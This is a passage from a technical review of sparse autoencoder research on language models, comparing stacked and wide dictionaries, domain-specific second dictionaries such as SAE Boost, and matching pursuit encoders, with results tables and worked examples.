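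The settings favoured the small SAEs too. Gadgil and colleagues searched over learning rates for the base SAE on GELU-1L and reused the result on the larger models. They describe no separate search for the wide SAE except to choose its target L0, although they cite evidence that lower learning rates can reduce the number of rarely active latents. A wide SAE with a learning rate tuned for it and as much training time as the stack would be a stronger baseline.

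If wide SAEs are hard to train, stacking would still be a useful training method. But its usefulness would not show that the error contains features a well-trained wide dictionary cannot learn.

### Stability across runs

The stack and the wide SAE differ most in stability. Gadgil and colleagues compare the direction of each latent in one run with the directions of all latents in the other four runs, and take the highest cosine similarity. Stability is the average of these values over the dictionary. A stability of 1 would mean every direction reappeared exactly in another run.

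Even random directions score above zero, because each one can be matched with any of about half a million candidates in the other runs of a stack or wide SAE. The first column below gives this chance level, estimated from the number of candidates and the dimension of the space.

| Stability | Random directions | Wide SAE | Base SAE | Stack | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L | 0.21 | 0.372 | 0.705 | 0.707 | 0.745 |
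| Pythia-160M | 0.17 | 0.204 | 0.677 | 0.680 | 0.731 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.10 | 0.268 | 0.581 | 0.583 | 0.633 |

On Pythia-160M, the wide SAE is barely more stable than a random dictionary. We would expect this if most of its latents had died early in training and kept roughly their initial directions. For instance, if 7% of its latents were as stable as those in the stack and the rest were random, its stability would be about 0.20.

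Another possible cause is the L0 target. With 1,024 active latents for 768 entries, many different dictionaries can reconstruct the activations well, so separate runs may learn different ones. *Sparse but Wrong* argues that an SAE fails to separate the model's features when its L0 is set incorrectly. Each stage of the stack learns its directions with only 128 active latents, whereas the wide SAE learns with 1,024. Matching the total L0 makes the reconstructions comparable, but it may be a poor setting for learning features. Training wide SAEs at several values of L0, including that of the base SAE, would show how much the L0 target matters.

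Other SAEs also show low agreement between runs. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) found that only 30% of features were shared between runs of an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. However, Leask and colleagues found a close counterpart for 94% of latents in their control experiment.

The stack's stability is almost identical to the base SAE's, so the latents in its later stages must recur between runs about as often as those in its first stage. Part of this stability comes from the stack having eight times as many candidates for a match. The larger pool raises stability by about 0.05 for the averaged SAEs, whose latents are ordinary base latents. After allowing for this effect, latents from the later stages recur slightly less often than base latents, but far more often than random directions would.

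This is evidence that the error contains structure that recurs across separate runs, but it doesn't show whether that structure is new. If a second-stage latent copies a direction from the first stage, it will match the same direction in the other runs and look just as stable.

Gadgil and colleagues checked for copying in the first version of their paper by counting latents with no neighbour above a cosine similarity of 0.7 in the same dictionary. The count rose with each added stage, faster than it did for the averaged SAEs. But that version had no wide SAE for comparison, and the count would also include any dead latents with random directions.

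An average over all latents can also misrepresent the ones that matter most to the model. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the loss rose when they removed each one. In TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, only 9% of the top 50 had a close match in another run, compared with about half of all latents. These top latents were unstable because different runs used different combinations of directions to reconstruct the same dominant direction in the activations. Adding an L1 penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2 raised the share of the top 50 with a match from 6% to 95% and changed reconstruction by less than 1%. The training loss can therefore greatly affect stability while barely changing how much of the activation the SAE explains.

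### Interpretability of the latents

The automated interpretability scores differ clearly on only one of the three models:

| Automated interpretability | Base SAE | Average of eight | Wide SAE | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L | 0.690 | 0.738 | 0.714 | 0.863 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.840 | 0.857 | 0.852 | 0.852 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.803 | 0.799 | 0.805 | 0.814 |

The score on GELU-1L is striking because the stack's first stage is an ordinary base SAE. If the first stage scored 0.690 and the sample contained equal numbers of latents from every stage, the other seven stages would have to average 0.888 to produce the stack's score. Latents trained on the error would then be considerably easier to explain than latents trained on the activations.

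But there are reasons to be careful with this result. The 95% confidence interval for the base SAE on GELU-1L is ±0.128, so some runs scored very differently from others. That much variation in one of eight stages should by itself give the stack an interval of about ±0.016, but the reported interval is only ±0.005, perhaps because the sample contained few first-stage latents. If the scoring followed SAEBench, a judge could get about 0.71 by always answering "no", so the low scores of the base and wide SAEs on GELU-1L may mean that the explanations or the judge failed in some runs.

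Averaging over the stack can also hide a weak stage. On Gemma, if the first stage scores 0.803 and the next six average 0.83, the last could score as low as 0.73 and the stack would still average 0.814. Latents that are never active cannot be scored, so a stage in which most latents had died would be judged only on those still active. Reporting each stage's score and its share of live latents would show whether any stage is weak.

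Gadgil and colleagues use these results to argue that a high total L0 need not make latents harder to interpret. This is a fair conclusion about individual latents, which the score tests one at a time. But someone who wants to explain a whole activation has to read every active latent, which on Pythia-160M could mean 1,024 explanations for a single token.

### Broad latents first, specific latents last

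Gadgil and colleagues compare an example latent from the first stage of each stack with one from the last. On Pythia-160M, the first-stage latent responds to words associated with programming, and the last-stage latent to narrower terms such as "tokens", "syntax error" and "Java". On Pythia-70M, which they used for practical tests, the first-stage latent responds to "your" and related pronouns, and the last-stage latent to statistical significance in research. They conclude that early stages learn broad features and late stages specific ones.

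Their other examples fit this less well. On GELU-1L, the first-stage latent responds to the single word "where", while the last-stage latent responds to a broader category, technical terms and symbols in equations and scientific discussions. On Gemma, the explanation of the last-stage latent combines numerical references with words about documentation, permissions and experiments, which are hard to see as a single feature.

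*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a progression from coarse structure to finer detail in an SAE that applies one dictionary repeatedly, so even a consistent order from broad to specific would not require eight dictionaries.

Connectivity, another measure in the study, gives broader evidence about the late stages. It is one minus the share of latent pairs that are ever active on the same token. Connectivity is 0.307 for the base SAE on GELU-1L, so 69% of pairs occur together at some point, and 0.945 for the stack, so only 5.5% do. Pairs within the first stage make up 1/64 of all pairs in the stack and account for about 1.1 of those 5.5 percentage points. Fewer than one in twenty of the remaining pairs ever occur together.

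Latents in the later stages must therefore be active much more rarely, or in much narrower contexts, than those in the first. Specific features would produce this pattern, but so would dead latents, which are never active alongside any others. The wide SAE has a similar connectivity of 0.959, so the stack has no clear advantage on this measure.

### Detecting concepts with one latent or several

If the stack contains better features, they should be useful for finding concepts in text. Gadgil and colleagues tested this mainly on Pythia-70M, with ReLU SAEs of 32,768 latents trained on 100 million tokens. For each concept, they chose the latent whose average strength over a text differed most between training texts with and without the concept. A simple classifier then used that latent alone to label new texts.

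| Accuracy with one latent | Base SAE | Average of eight | Wide SAE | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of Amazon reviews | 0.618 | 0.631 | 0.600 | 0.624 |
| Programming language of code | 0.711 | 0.715 | 0.682 | 0.682 |
| Topic of news articles | 0.733 | 0.742 | 0.746 | 0.759 |
| Language of parliamentary documents | 0.938 | 0.943 | 0.942 | 0.920 |

The stack beat the wide SAE on two tasks, tied on one and lost on one, and the confidence intervals overlap. It did worse than the base SAE on two tasks even though a stack contains all the latents of its own first stage, so the selection rule must sometimes have picked a worse latent from a later stage. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that late-stage latents can be so specific that they fit the training texts but don't generalise. The rule also compares raw activation strengths, so it favours latents that activate strongly over those that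 separate the texts cleanly.

With two latents, the stack's accuracy rose to 0.658, 0.725, 0.803 and 0.963 on the four tasks. It beat the averaged SAEs on all four, though by only 0.003 on sentiment. The paper gives no two-latent results for the wide SAE. With five latents, the stack beats the wide SAE by less than one percentage point on every task. If the stack splits a concept into specific parts, we would expect the concept to need several latents, but the wide SAE is practically as good with five.

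Results on the larger models are similarly mixed. On Pythia-160M, the stack beat the wide SAE on two of four tasks. On Gemma, it was ahead on all four, but its only large lead was in identifying the language of parliamentary documents, where its accuracy was 0.867 against 0.738 for the wide SAE. The much smaller base SAE also beat the wide SAE on that task, with an accuracy of 0.835.

### Removing gender cues from a profession classifier

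A second practical test favours the stack more clearly. Gadgil and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish two professions using short biographies. In the biased training data, for example, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could rely on gender. They found the 20 latents that contributed most to detecting gender, set them to zero, trained the classifier again and tested it on balanced data.

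The score is the share of the lost accuracy that removing the latents restores. If the biased classifier is right 60% of the time, a classifier trained on balanced data is right 90% of the time, and removing the latents raises the biased classifier to 75%, the score is 0.5. A negative score means that removing the latents made the classifier worse.

| Professions | Pythia-70M, wide | Pythia-70M, stack | Pythia-160M, wide | Pythia-160M, stack | Gemma, wide | Gemma, stack |
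|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor, nurse | 0.047 | 0.066 | 0.559 | 0.778 | 0.154 | 0.594 |
| Architect, journalist | 0.006 | 0.013 | 0.703 | 0.802 | −0.339 | −0.528 |
| Surgeon, psychologist | 0.037 | 0.045 | 0.729 | 0.746 | 0.291 | 0.415 |
| Attorney, teacher | 0.021 | 0.029 | 0.358 | 0.341 | −0.252 | 0.237 |

The stack did better in 10 of the 12 comparisons, but the practical effect on Pythia-70M is tiny, with less than 7% of the lost accuracy restored in the best case. The Gemma scores vary a lot between runs, with confidence intervals of up to ±0.27. Only some of the differences are clear, such as the one for professors and nurses on Gemma.

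On Pythia-70M, the averaged SAEs did worse than a single base SAE. Gadgil and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. Eight SAEs can contain eight versions of the same gender latent, they say, so removing 20 latents leaves many others in place. If the later stages of the stack mostly copied the first, the stack should have the same problem, but it beat its base SAE in 11 of the 12 comparisons across the three models.

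Another SAEBench test supports this. It removes the latents linked to one class of text and measures whether only that class becomes harder to detect. On Pythia-160M, the averaged SAEs scored 0.016, far below the base SAE's 0.264, while the stack scored 0.270. So the later stages probably contain more than copies of first-stage latents, at least for the concepts in these tests. However, the wide SAE scored slightly higher than the stack, at 0.289, and also scored higher on Gemma, at 0.138 to the stack's 0.117.

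The stack and the wide SAE scored almost the same on the remaining SAEBench tests. On RAVEL, which tests whether one attribute of an entity can be changed without changing others, the stack led by 0.005 or less on every model. On Gemma, feature absorption was rarer in both the stack and the wide SAE (0.2%) than in the base SAE (0.6%), which is weak evidence that the extra latents help in either arrangement.

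### Later work on multi-stage dictionaries

No later study appears to have repeated the comparison between a stack of dictionaries trained on successive errors and one wide dictionary. Some recent methods look similar but don't train on another SAE's error. *ReSAE* (2026) uses a regression to predict a layer's activation from an earlier layer, trains an SAE on what the regression misses, and compares it with an ordinary SAE that has the same 65,536 latents. Zhao and colleagues group related concepts by training a second SAE on the first one's decoder directions. Koriagin and colleagues do train a second dictionary on SAE error, but they use a small one to adapt an existing SAE to specialised text.

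## A small second dictionary for chemistry, Russian and UN debates

Every stage in the stacks of eight trained on the same mixture of text. SAE Boost (Koriagin and colleagues, July 2025) instead changes the text between stages. It freezes an SAE trained on general web text and trains a much smaller second dictionary on the SAE's error in one domain, such as chemistry or Russian. A dictionary learns latents for whatever is common in its training text, so it can miss features that the language model uses constantly in Russian. Koriagin and colleagues call this feature blindness.

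### Design

The main experiments use the residual stream after layer 24 of the language model Qwen 2.5 7B. The first SAE trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and has about 50 latents active per token. The second has 1,024 latents, with about five active per token, and trained on a billion tokens from one domain: chemistry texts, Russian web pages or United Nations debates. Koriagin and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B with a public SAE from Llama Scope.

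Both Qwen SAEs use BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest activations across a whole batch of tokens. The figure of five second-stage latents per token is therefore an average, and one token can use ten while another uses none. After training, fixed thresholds replace this rule, so a latent's activity no longer depends on the other tokens in the batch.

The second encoder reads the original activation, so the two SAEs can be joined into one that runs in a single pass.

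Leaving out the second decoder's bias protects the reconstruction of text outside the domain. Suppose the first SAE's error averages (0, 2) on Russian text and zero on English. A bias of (0, 2) would correct the Russian average but add a squared error of 4 to an English token that the first SAE had reconstructed perfectly. A latent that is active only on Russian can add (0, 2) to Russian tokens without changing English ones.

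### Gains in each domain

In the table, loss is the language model's cross-entropy when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. The last column is the share of the first SAE's unexplained variance that the second dictionary explains.

| Model and text | Explained variance | Loss | L0 | Unexplained variance removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, chemistry | 0.571 → 0.716 | 0.935 → 0.767 | 47 → 52 | 34% |
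| Qwen, Russian | 0.455 → 0.725 | 4.716 → 2.060 | 57 → 62 | 50% |
| Qwen, UN debates | 0.693 → 0.774 | 2.464 → 2.279 | 56 → 61 | 26% |
| Llama, chemistry | 0.551 → 0.702 | 1.208 → 0.995 | 52 → 57 | 34% |
| Llama, Russian | 0.657 → 0.713 | 2.538 → 2.411 | 54 → 59 | 16% |
| Llama, UN debates | 0.668 → 0.756 | 2.350 → 2.240 | 55 → 60 | 27% |

Five more active latents recover half of the missing variance on Russian, which is a large effect. The paper does not give the losses of the unmodified models, so we can't tell how much of the damage to the model's predictions remains.

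The two results on Russian differ because only one of the first SAEs was much worse on Russian than on general text. The Llama Scope SAE explained almost as much of the variance on Russian (0.657) as on general text (0.672), so the second dictionary added little. The Qwen SAE explained 0.719 on general text but only 0.455 on Russian. It also did worse on six other languages, explaining between 0.348 (Japanese) and 0.568 (Dutch). Adding a second dictionary raised all six to between 0.695 and 0.748, roughly the level the first SAE reached on general text.

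*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that in SAEs with an L1 penalty, unfamiliar inputs need more active latents and often leave a larger error. In the Qwen experiments, the error was clearly larger, but the number of active latents (L0) did not rise consistently. The first SAE used 50 latents per token on general text, 57 on Russian and 47 on chemistry. A low L0 therefore does not show that a dictionary covers a domain well.

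Adding a second dictionary hardly changes the results on general text. Explained variance on Qwen stayed at 0.719 with the Russian or UN dictionary and fell to 0.717 with the chemistry one. On Llama, explained variance and loss also changed by less than 1%.

### Several domains at once

Several second dictionaries can run at once because each reads the original activation. But each was trained to correct only the first SAE's error, without the others present. If two of them have learned the same missing feature and it appears with strength 2, together they add 4. That leaves an error of 2, as large as the error with neither dictionary.

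The dictionaries interfered only slightly with each other. With all three active on Qwen, explained variance fell from 0.716 to 0.711 on chemistry, from 0.725 to 0.714 on Russian and from 0.774 to 0.770 on UN debates. On general text it was between 0.712 and 0.715. These three domains have little in common, so they are an easy test of whether corrections can be added together. Dictionaries for Italian and Portuguese would be a harder test.

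### Undertraining

A second dictionary can do harm if training stops too soon. Koriagin and colleagues found that with fewer than 100 million tokens, it could reduce explained variance on general text by up to 31%, which on Qwen would mean a fall from 0.719 to about 0.50. Past 200 million tokens, the change was below 1%. (The caption to their training curve puts the danger zone lower, below 50 million.)

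This may be because the second dictionary never sees general text during training, so nothing directly penalises a latent for being active there. An encoder that reads the activation also picks up interference from features the first SAE has already reconstructed. Early in training, the latents presumably still respond to many unrelated inputs, and each false activation adds an unwanted vector to the reconstruction. Measuring only the fit on the target domain would not reveal the problem.

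Many specialised subjects cannot supply a hundred million tokens. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026), Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov found that SAE quality depends mainly on the number of unique activations, and that after a short initial range, replaying a stored set works about as well as collecting new ones. Some of the 100 million tokens could therefore be repeats. However, they tested ordinary SAEs, and the next studies show that repeating very little text has drawbacks.

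### Adding latents to the frozen dictionary directly

Koriagin and colleagues also tried a method closer to widening. They added 1,024 new latents to the frozen first SAE and trained only those, on the same billion tokens, to help reconstruct the whole activation. Here are the results on Qwen, with random starting weights for the UN debates:

| | SAE Boost: explained variance | SAE Boost: L0 | Extended SAE: explained variance | Extended SAE: L0 |
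|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.716 | 52 | 0.726 | 56 |
| Russian | 0.725 | 62 | 0.741 | 71 |
| UN debates | 0.774 | 61 | 0.774 | 64 |

On general text, the extended SAE explained slightly less than SAE Boost, with 0.708 against 0.719 after training on Russian. In a second version of the extended SAE, the new latents started as copies of the old ones most active in the domain. This version reached 0.770 on UN debates, also with 64 active latents.

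On paper, the two methods have different targets, the error $e$ for SAE Boost and the activation $x$ for the extended SAE. But if the old latents keep the same strengths, the two reconstruction losses are identical:

$$\|x - (\hat{x} + \hat{e})\|^2 = \|e - \hat{e}\|^2$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the first SAE's output and $\hat{e}$ is what the new latents add. With ReLU latents and the same sparsity penalty, the two methods would be identical, so the difference must come from BatchTopK. If old and new latents share one limit on the number of active latents, a new latent can displace an old one, which changes $\hat{x}$ and therefore the error that the new latents have to fit. Koriagin and colleagues suspect that competition between old and new latents explains the weaker results on general text, but they do not describe the extended SAE's limit.

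Competition also changes which directions the new latents learn. Suppose the first SAE has a latent with direction (1, 0), a missing feature has direction (0, 1), and both features appear together in chemistry text, giving the activation (1, 1). In SAE Boost, the old latent stays active, the error is (0, 1), and the second dictionary learns the missing feature. In an extended SAE with one active latent per token, the best new direction is (0.71, 0.71), because a latent with that direction can reconstruct the activation by itself, and it displaces the old latent. This direction combines the two features, as in the earlier example of code and Python.

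The extended SAE's higher explained variance on Russian came with nine more active latents per token, and those might account for the whole difference. The only evidence on this is from UN debates, where Koriagin and colleagues varied the number of active second-stage latents:

| Active second-stage latents (target) | Total L0 | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61 | 0.774 |
| 10 | 66 | 0.781 |
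| 20 | 76 | 0.788 |
| 50 | 106 | 0.798 |

At the extended SAE's L0 of 64, interpolation puts SAE Boost at about 0.778, slightly ahead of both extended versions. Applying the same increments to Russian would raise SAE Boost from 0.725 to about 0.735 at an L0 of 71, still below the extended SAE's 0.741. But the first five latents removed more than three times as much variance on Russian as on UN debates. If further latents helped in the same proportion, SAE Boost would reach about 0.758 and overtake the extended SAE. The L0 gap could therefore explain the result, and the methods may be about equally good at matched L0. The paper doesn't report the spread over repeated training runs, and differences this small could also be chance.

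Both methods keep the old directions fixed, so neither is a wide dictionary trained from scratch. The fairest baseline for Russian would be an SAE with 1,024 more latents, trained from the start on a mixture of English and Russian. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) shows how to control such a comparison. Each of its matched pairs has one SAE trained on English Wikipedia and one trained on 21 languages, with the same architecture and settings and 2.1 billion training tokens each.

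### Fine-tuning the whole dictionary

When Koriagin and colleagues let all of the first SAE's weights change, the fit in the domain improved far more than with SAE Boost. Full fine-tuning on Qwen explained 0.837 of the variance on chemistry, 0.829 on Russian and 0.850 on UN debates, each with only 50 active latents. A sparse dictionary that can devote all its latents to the domain can therefore explain much of the error that SAE Boost leaves. But the fine-tuned SAEs did worse on general text, where explained variance fell to between 0.448 and 0.517 and L0 rose to between 66 and 95. Koriagin and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on mixtures of general text and UN debates, and report that SAE Boost came closer to doing well on both.

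Another baseline was the original SAE plus the 1,024 latents that had changed direction most during full fine-tuning. Koriagin and colleagues call this stitching, a name also used for the novelty test described earlier. The combined dictionary reached only 0.505 on Russian, achieving 13% of the gain from full fine-tuning, and its share of the gain was even smaller in the other two domains. One reason could be that a latent that has drifted still overlaps with its original, so the overlap is counted twice when both are active. Another is that fine-tuning may improve the fit through small changes to thousands of latents.

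Jacob Drori's *Domain-specific SAEs* (2024) supports the second explanation. A year before SAE Boost, Drori tried much the same idea on layer 12 of Gemma 2B with school and college textbooks. Drori trained a small SAE on the error of a frozen general SAE, then compared it with fine-tuning and with a small SAE trained from scratch on the textbooks. Fine-tuning improved the reconstruction but barely changed the encoder. The text that most activated each latent stayed the same, and so did the latent's explanation.

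Fine-tuning and training from scratch restored the model's predictions slightly better than the second-stage SAE did, but the second-stage latents fired less often on ordinary web text and were less similar to existing ones. Drori and a colleague also rated 100 random latents from each small SAE for how specific they were to college mathematics, without knowing which SAE each came from, then repeated the test for biology. The second-stage latents scored higher in both subjects, and the raters marked 22 of 200 as particularly nice, compared with 7 of 200 from the SAE trained from scratch. The ratings are subjective, but blinding and random sampling make them better evidence than hand-picked examples.

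### Evidence that the new latents are new features

Koriagin and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence that SAE Boost finds features the first SAE lacked. On UN debates, its latents were less similar to the first SAE's directions than the latents of the extended or stitched versions were. We would expect some of this difference because SAE Boost is trained on the first SAE's error, which no longer contains most of what the old latents supply, so it is less likely to learn their directions. A direction can also be new without matching any feature, as the contrast latent for Python was.

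They also took five second-stage latents for chemistry and looked up the three closest directions in the first SAE. For a latent that responds to oxygen in chemical contexts, these were latents for numerical thresholds, people's names and phrases about risk. For hydrogen chemistry, the closest was a latent for personal relationships. These poor matches are meant to show that the second-stage latents are new, but the examples are hand-picked. They also show only that no latent for oxygen in the first SAE points in the same direction, not whether one is active on the same words.

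The interpretability scores cover all 1,024 second-stage chemistry latents and a random sample of 1,024 latents from the first SAE. The second-stage latents averaged 0.75 on detection and 0.68 on fuzzing, compared with 0.67 and 0.64 for the first SAE's latents. With samples this large, the gap in detection is unlikely to be due to chance. But the second-stage latents were scored on chemistry text and the others on FineWeb-Edu. Chemistry text has a narrow vocabulary and regular phrasing, which may make any latent easier to describe. Scoring the first SAE's latents on chemistry text as well would separate the effect of the text from the effect of the dictionary. Without that test, the comparison shows only that most of the new latents can be explained about as well as ordinary ones.

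A map of latents from seven languages is more suggestive. Koriagin and colleagues trained a second dictionary for each language and plotted the latents in two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to keep similar items close together. Russian latents landed next to Polish ones, Italian next to Portuguese, and German next to Dutch, while Japanese formed a separate cluster. All seven dictionaries learned the error of the same frozen SAE, so a distortion that the SAE introduced in every language would not by itself group the latents by language family. The model probably represents structure that related languages share, and the second dictionaries captured some of it.

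It is still unclear how much of the gain depends on specific features. Part of the Russian error may be a constant offset, as in the example of the bias, and a single latent active on nearly all Russian text would correct it. That latent would represent a real property, the language of the text, but the gain from it would not show that the dictionary had found a thousand features. An easy check would be to measure how much of the variance in the Russian error one fixed vector explains.

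### Training text as the cause

SAE Boost changes the training text and adds latents at the same time. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, changed only the text. They trained two SAEs on the chat version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, each with 32,768 latents, using 400 million tokens for each. One was trained on the Pile and the other on conversations with chatbots. On conversations, the chat SAE explained 81% of the variance with 57 active latents, while the Pile SAE explained 75% with 75 active latents. On the Pile, the chat SAE explained 74% and the Pile SAE explained 81%.

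Kissane and colleagues then looked for a direction that earlier research had tied to the model's refusals of harmful requests. One latent from the chat SAE approximated it better than a combination of 32 latents from the Pile SAE. They suggest that harmful instructions are too rare in the Pile for the SAE to learn a latent for them. They trained only one SAE per dataset, but this is still the clearest evidence that an SAE can fail to isolate a feature because the feature is rare in its training text.

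Making an SAE wider does not reliably make up for text missing from its training data. In September 2024 Anthropic reported that its largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, with 34 million latents, had few features specific to bioweapons. Much more specific features appeared when researchers added synthetic text about bioweapons to the training mixture and trained a new SAE, without a second stage.

In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) fine-tuned a general SAE to capture rare concepts. Starting from about 9,000 tokens of physics papers, they collected 13.9 million tokens of similar text from a web corpus and used them to fine-tune a 16,384-latent SAE for Gemma 2B. At the same L0, the model predicted physics text better with this SAE than with one fine-tuned on the whole corpus. Training for several passes over the original 9,000 tokens improved results on similar papers but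 worsened them on physics text in another format.

Muhamed and colleagues tested whether the SAE had learned rare concepts by checking which words each latent's direction makes the model more likely to output. The specialised SAE covered more of the rare words in physics papers. This is compatible with Drori's finding that fine-tuned latents keep their old meanings, because this test measures the decoder while Drori's measures the encoder. A latent can acquire a direction that promotes a physics term while its encoder still responds to the same text as before.

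They also altered the loss so that the worst-reconstructed inputs dominate it. For $N$ inputs with losses $L_i$, the new objective is

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_i}\right)$$

When $t$ is tiny, this is close to the ordinary average, and as $t$ grows it approaches the largest loss in the batch. For losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the average is 2, while $t = 10$ gives about 4.9. SAEs trained this way had more predictable latents than the general SAE, but ordinary fine-tuning did not make latents more predictable.

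When used to remove gender cues from a profession classifier, the specialised SAE raised accuracy on the worst-served group from 76.0% to 88.5%. Most of the specialised SAE's advantage disappeared when Muhamed and colleagues retrained the classifier after removing the cues, with the general SAE reaching 89.0% and the specialised one 89.5%.

O'Neill and colleagues trained their medical SAEs from scratch with the same numbers of latents as the general SAEs, so the medical SAEs' better fit on medical text must come from how they used their latents. On that text, several of the general SAE's well-scored latents responded to words such as "often", "get" and "a", while the medical SAE had latents for femur fractures and for a test that distinguishes bacteria.

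### Error on familiar text

These studies are good evidence that an SAE misses features that were rare in its training text, and that a second dictionary can learn some of them. It can learn them easily because they are common in the new text. With five of 1,024 latents active per token, the average second-stage latent is active on about one token in 200. A latent for Russian grammar reduces the error much more for a dictionary trained on Russian than for a general SAE trained on English.

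The first SAE has already had the chance to learn whatever most reduced its loss on familiar text, so adding a thousand latents would help much less there. As a rough guide, the formula that Engels and colleagues fitted to Gemma 2 9B predicts that going from 32,768 latents to 33,792 at the same L0 would lower the FVU by about 0.001. Five more active latents per token would lower it further, but the gain of 0.27 on Russian is still far larger.

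Koriagin and colleagues did not train a second dictionary on the first SAE's FineWeb-Edu error. Doing so with the same 1,024 latents and five active per token would show how much of the gain comes from the change of text and how much from the extra stage.

Matching the text does not remove the whole problem either. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) tried to detect harmful requests to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised in ways that were not in the detector's training data. Fine-tuning the SAEs on conversations helped, but it closed only about half of the gap to a linear classifier that used the activation itself. Retraining the SAEs from scratch on conversations did about as well as fine-tuning. A linear classifier that used the whole SAE reconstruction also did significantly worse on the new disguises than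 the one that used the activation, which suggests that some of the useful information was still in the error.

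## Explaining the error without a second sparse dictionary

A second dictionary helps if the first one lacks some of the model's features. But the first dictionary may already contain the right directions, and its encoder may give them the wrong strengths. A better encoder could then remove the error without new latents. The error may also have structure that no short sum of directions can represent, in which case another sparse dictionary would not capture it. Researchers have tested both ideas, and have also tried to predict the error from earlier parts of the model.

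### Choosing the strengths again

To test the encoder separately, researchers keep the dictionary and replace the encoder with a search for the few directions and strengths that best reconstruct each activation. The search needs a limit on the number of active latents, because a large dictionary could reconstruct any activation exactly by using all its directions. Finding the best combination under this limit would take far too long, so practical methods are greedy.

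Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and both features are present, with strengths 3 and 2. The activation is then (4.2, 1.6). Matching pursuit takes the inner product of the activation with each direction, which gives 4.2 and 3.8. It picks the first latent, gives it a strength of 4.2 and subtracts (4.2, 0). The remainder is (0, 1.6), whose inner products with the two directions are 0 and 1.28, so the second latent gets a strength of 1.28. The search finds both features, but it assigns part of the second feature's contribution to the first latent.

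Orthogonal matching pursuit would solve for both strengths together at the second step and get 3 and 2. Gradient pursuit is a cheaper approximation that runs well on GPUs. After each selection, it adjusts the strengths of all the latents selected so far, moving them in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Here are its first four steps on the example:

| Step | First strength | Second strength | Remainder | Length of remainder |
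|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.20 | 0 | (0, 1.60) | 1.60 |
| 2 | 4.20 | 1.28 | (−0.77, 0.58) | 0.96 |
| 3 | 3.43 | 1.28 | (0, 0.58) | 0.58 |
| 4 | 3.43 | 1.74 | (−0.28, 0.21) | 0.35 |

The strengths approach 3 and 2. With a real dictionary, most steps also add a new latent.

In Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, Lewis Smith applied gradient pursuit to SAE dictionaries from a one-layer language model. With the same number of active latents, gradient pursuit recovered more of the model's loss than the original encoders did. It did very badly with a random dictionary of the same size, so it depends on the learned directions. The best dictionary came from an SAE trained with an L0 of 99, even when gradient pursuit used far fewer latents. Training with too few active latents therefore seems to produce worse directions, which can't be fixed by choosing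 different strengths afterwards.

Engels and colleagues tried the same method on much stronger SAEs, the Gemma Scope dictionaries at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with an L0 near 60. For each activation, gradient pursuit used exactly as many latents as the original encoder. The total FVU fell by 3% to 5%. If this reduction is relative, the FVU of the 16,000-latent SAE would fall from 0.311 to about 0.30, whereas widening that dictionary to a million latents lowered it to 0.219.

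The nonlinear error hardly changed, as mentioned earlier, and they suspect that the search mainly removed simple linear errors such as shrinkage. Besides wrong directions and the limit on active latents, missing features that overlap with learned ones could explain the nonlinear error that remains. (A greedy search can also miss the best combination, so the true share of encoding mistakes may be somewhat larger than 3% to 5%.)

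Theory gives some reason to expect encoding mistakes. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove that an encoder made of one linear map and a fixed nonlinearity cannot return the right feature strengths for every input, even with the correct dictionary. The result applies when a model has more features than dimensions and at least two features can be active together. The theorem does not give the size of the mistakes.

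*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) analyses random directions, for which a rough estimate is possible. If $k$ features are active with strength 1 in $d$ dimensions, the interference at any one detector has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{k/d}$, which is 0.13 for 60 features in the 3,584 dimensions of Gemma 2 9B. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would then activate falsely about once in 18,000 tokens. That makes about one false activation per token in a dictionary of 16,000 latents, but almost 60 in a dictionary of a million, about as many as the true ones. A trained encoder can do better by adjusting its rows and thresholds, but must trade false activations against missed features.

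This estimate seems inconsistent with the small gain from gradient pursuit. One explanation is that the frozen dictionary was trained with a one-step encoder. If that encoder could not detect a feature during training, the dictionary probably has no direction for it, so a better search afterwards cannot find it. Testing this requires training the dictionary and the search together.

### Training a dictionary with matching pursuit

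Costa and colleagues did this in *From Flat to Hierarchical*. Their matching pursuit SAE runs matching pursuit with the dictionary's own directions as detectors, so it has no separate encoder. Training adjusts the directions to make the final remainder small. This is like a stack in which each stage has one active latent and all stages share a dictionary.

From the second step on, the SAE encodes a remainder that depends on which latents it has already selected. It can therefore detect features that a single linear encoding of the activation would miss. Costa and colleagues suggest that this could explain dark matter. The model would still represent each missing feature as a direction, but the SAE could detect it only after subtracting others. On this account, the error contains missing features because the encoder fails to detect them.

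The first test of the matching pursuit SAE used 20 synthetic features in 20 dimensions. Eleven were at the top level, and three of these had three children each, which appeared only with their parent. When all the directions were perpendicular, ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs mixed the parents' directions into the children's latents, while the matching pursuit SAE recovered every direction and strength. It also did so when features on the same level had a correlation of 0.3, but recovery was partial at 0.6 and worse at 0.9. The test shows that the method can handle hierarchy, but with as many dimensions as features, it involves little of the interference that makes encoding difficult in a language model.

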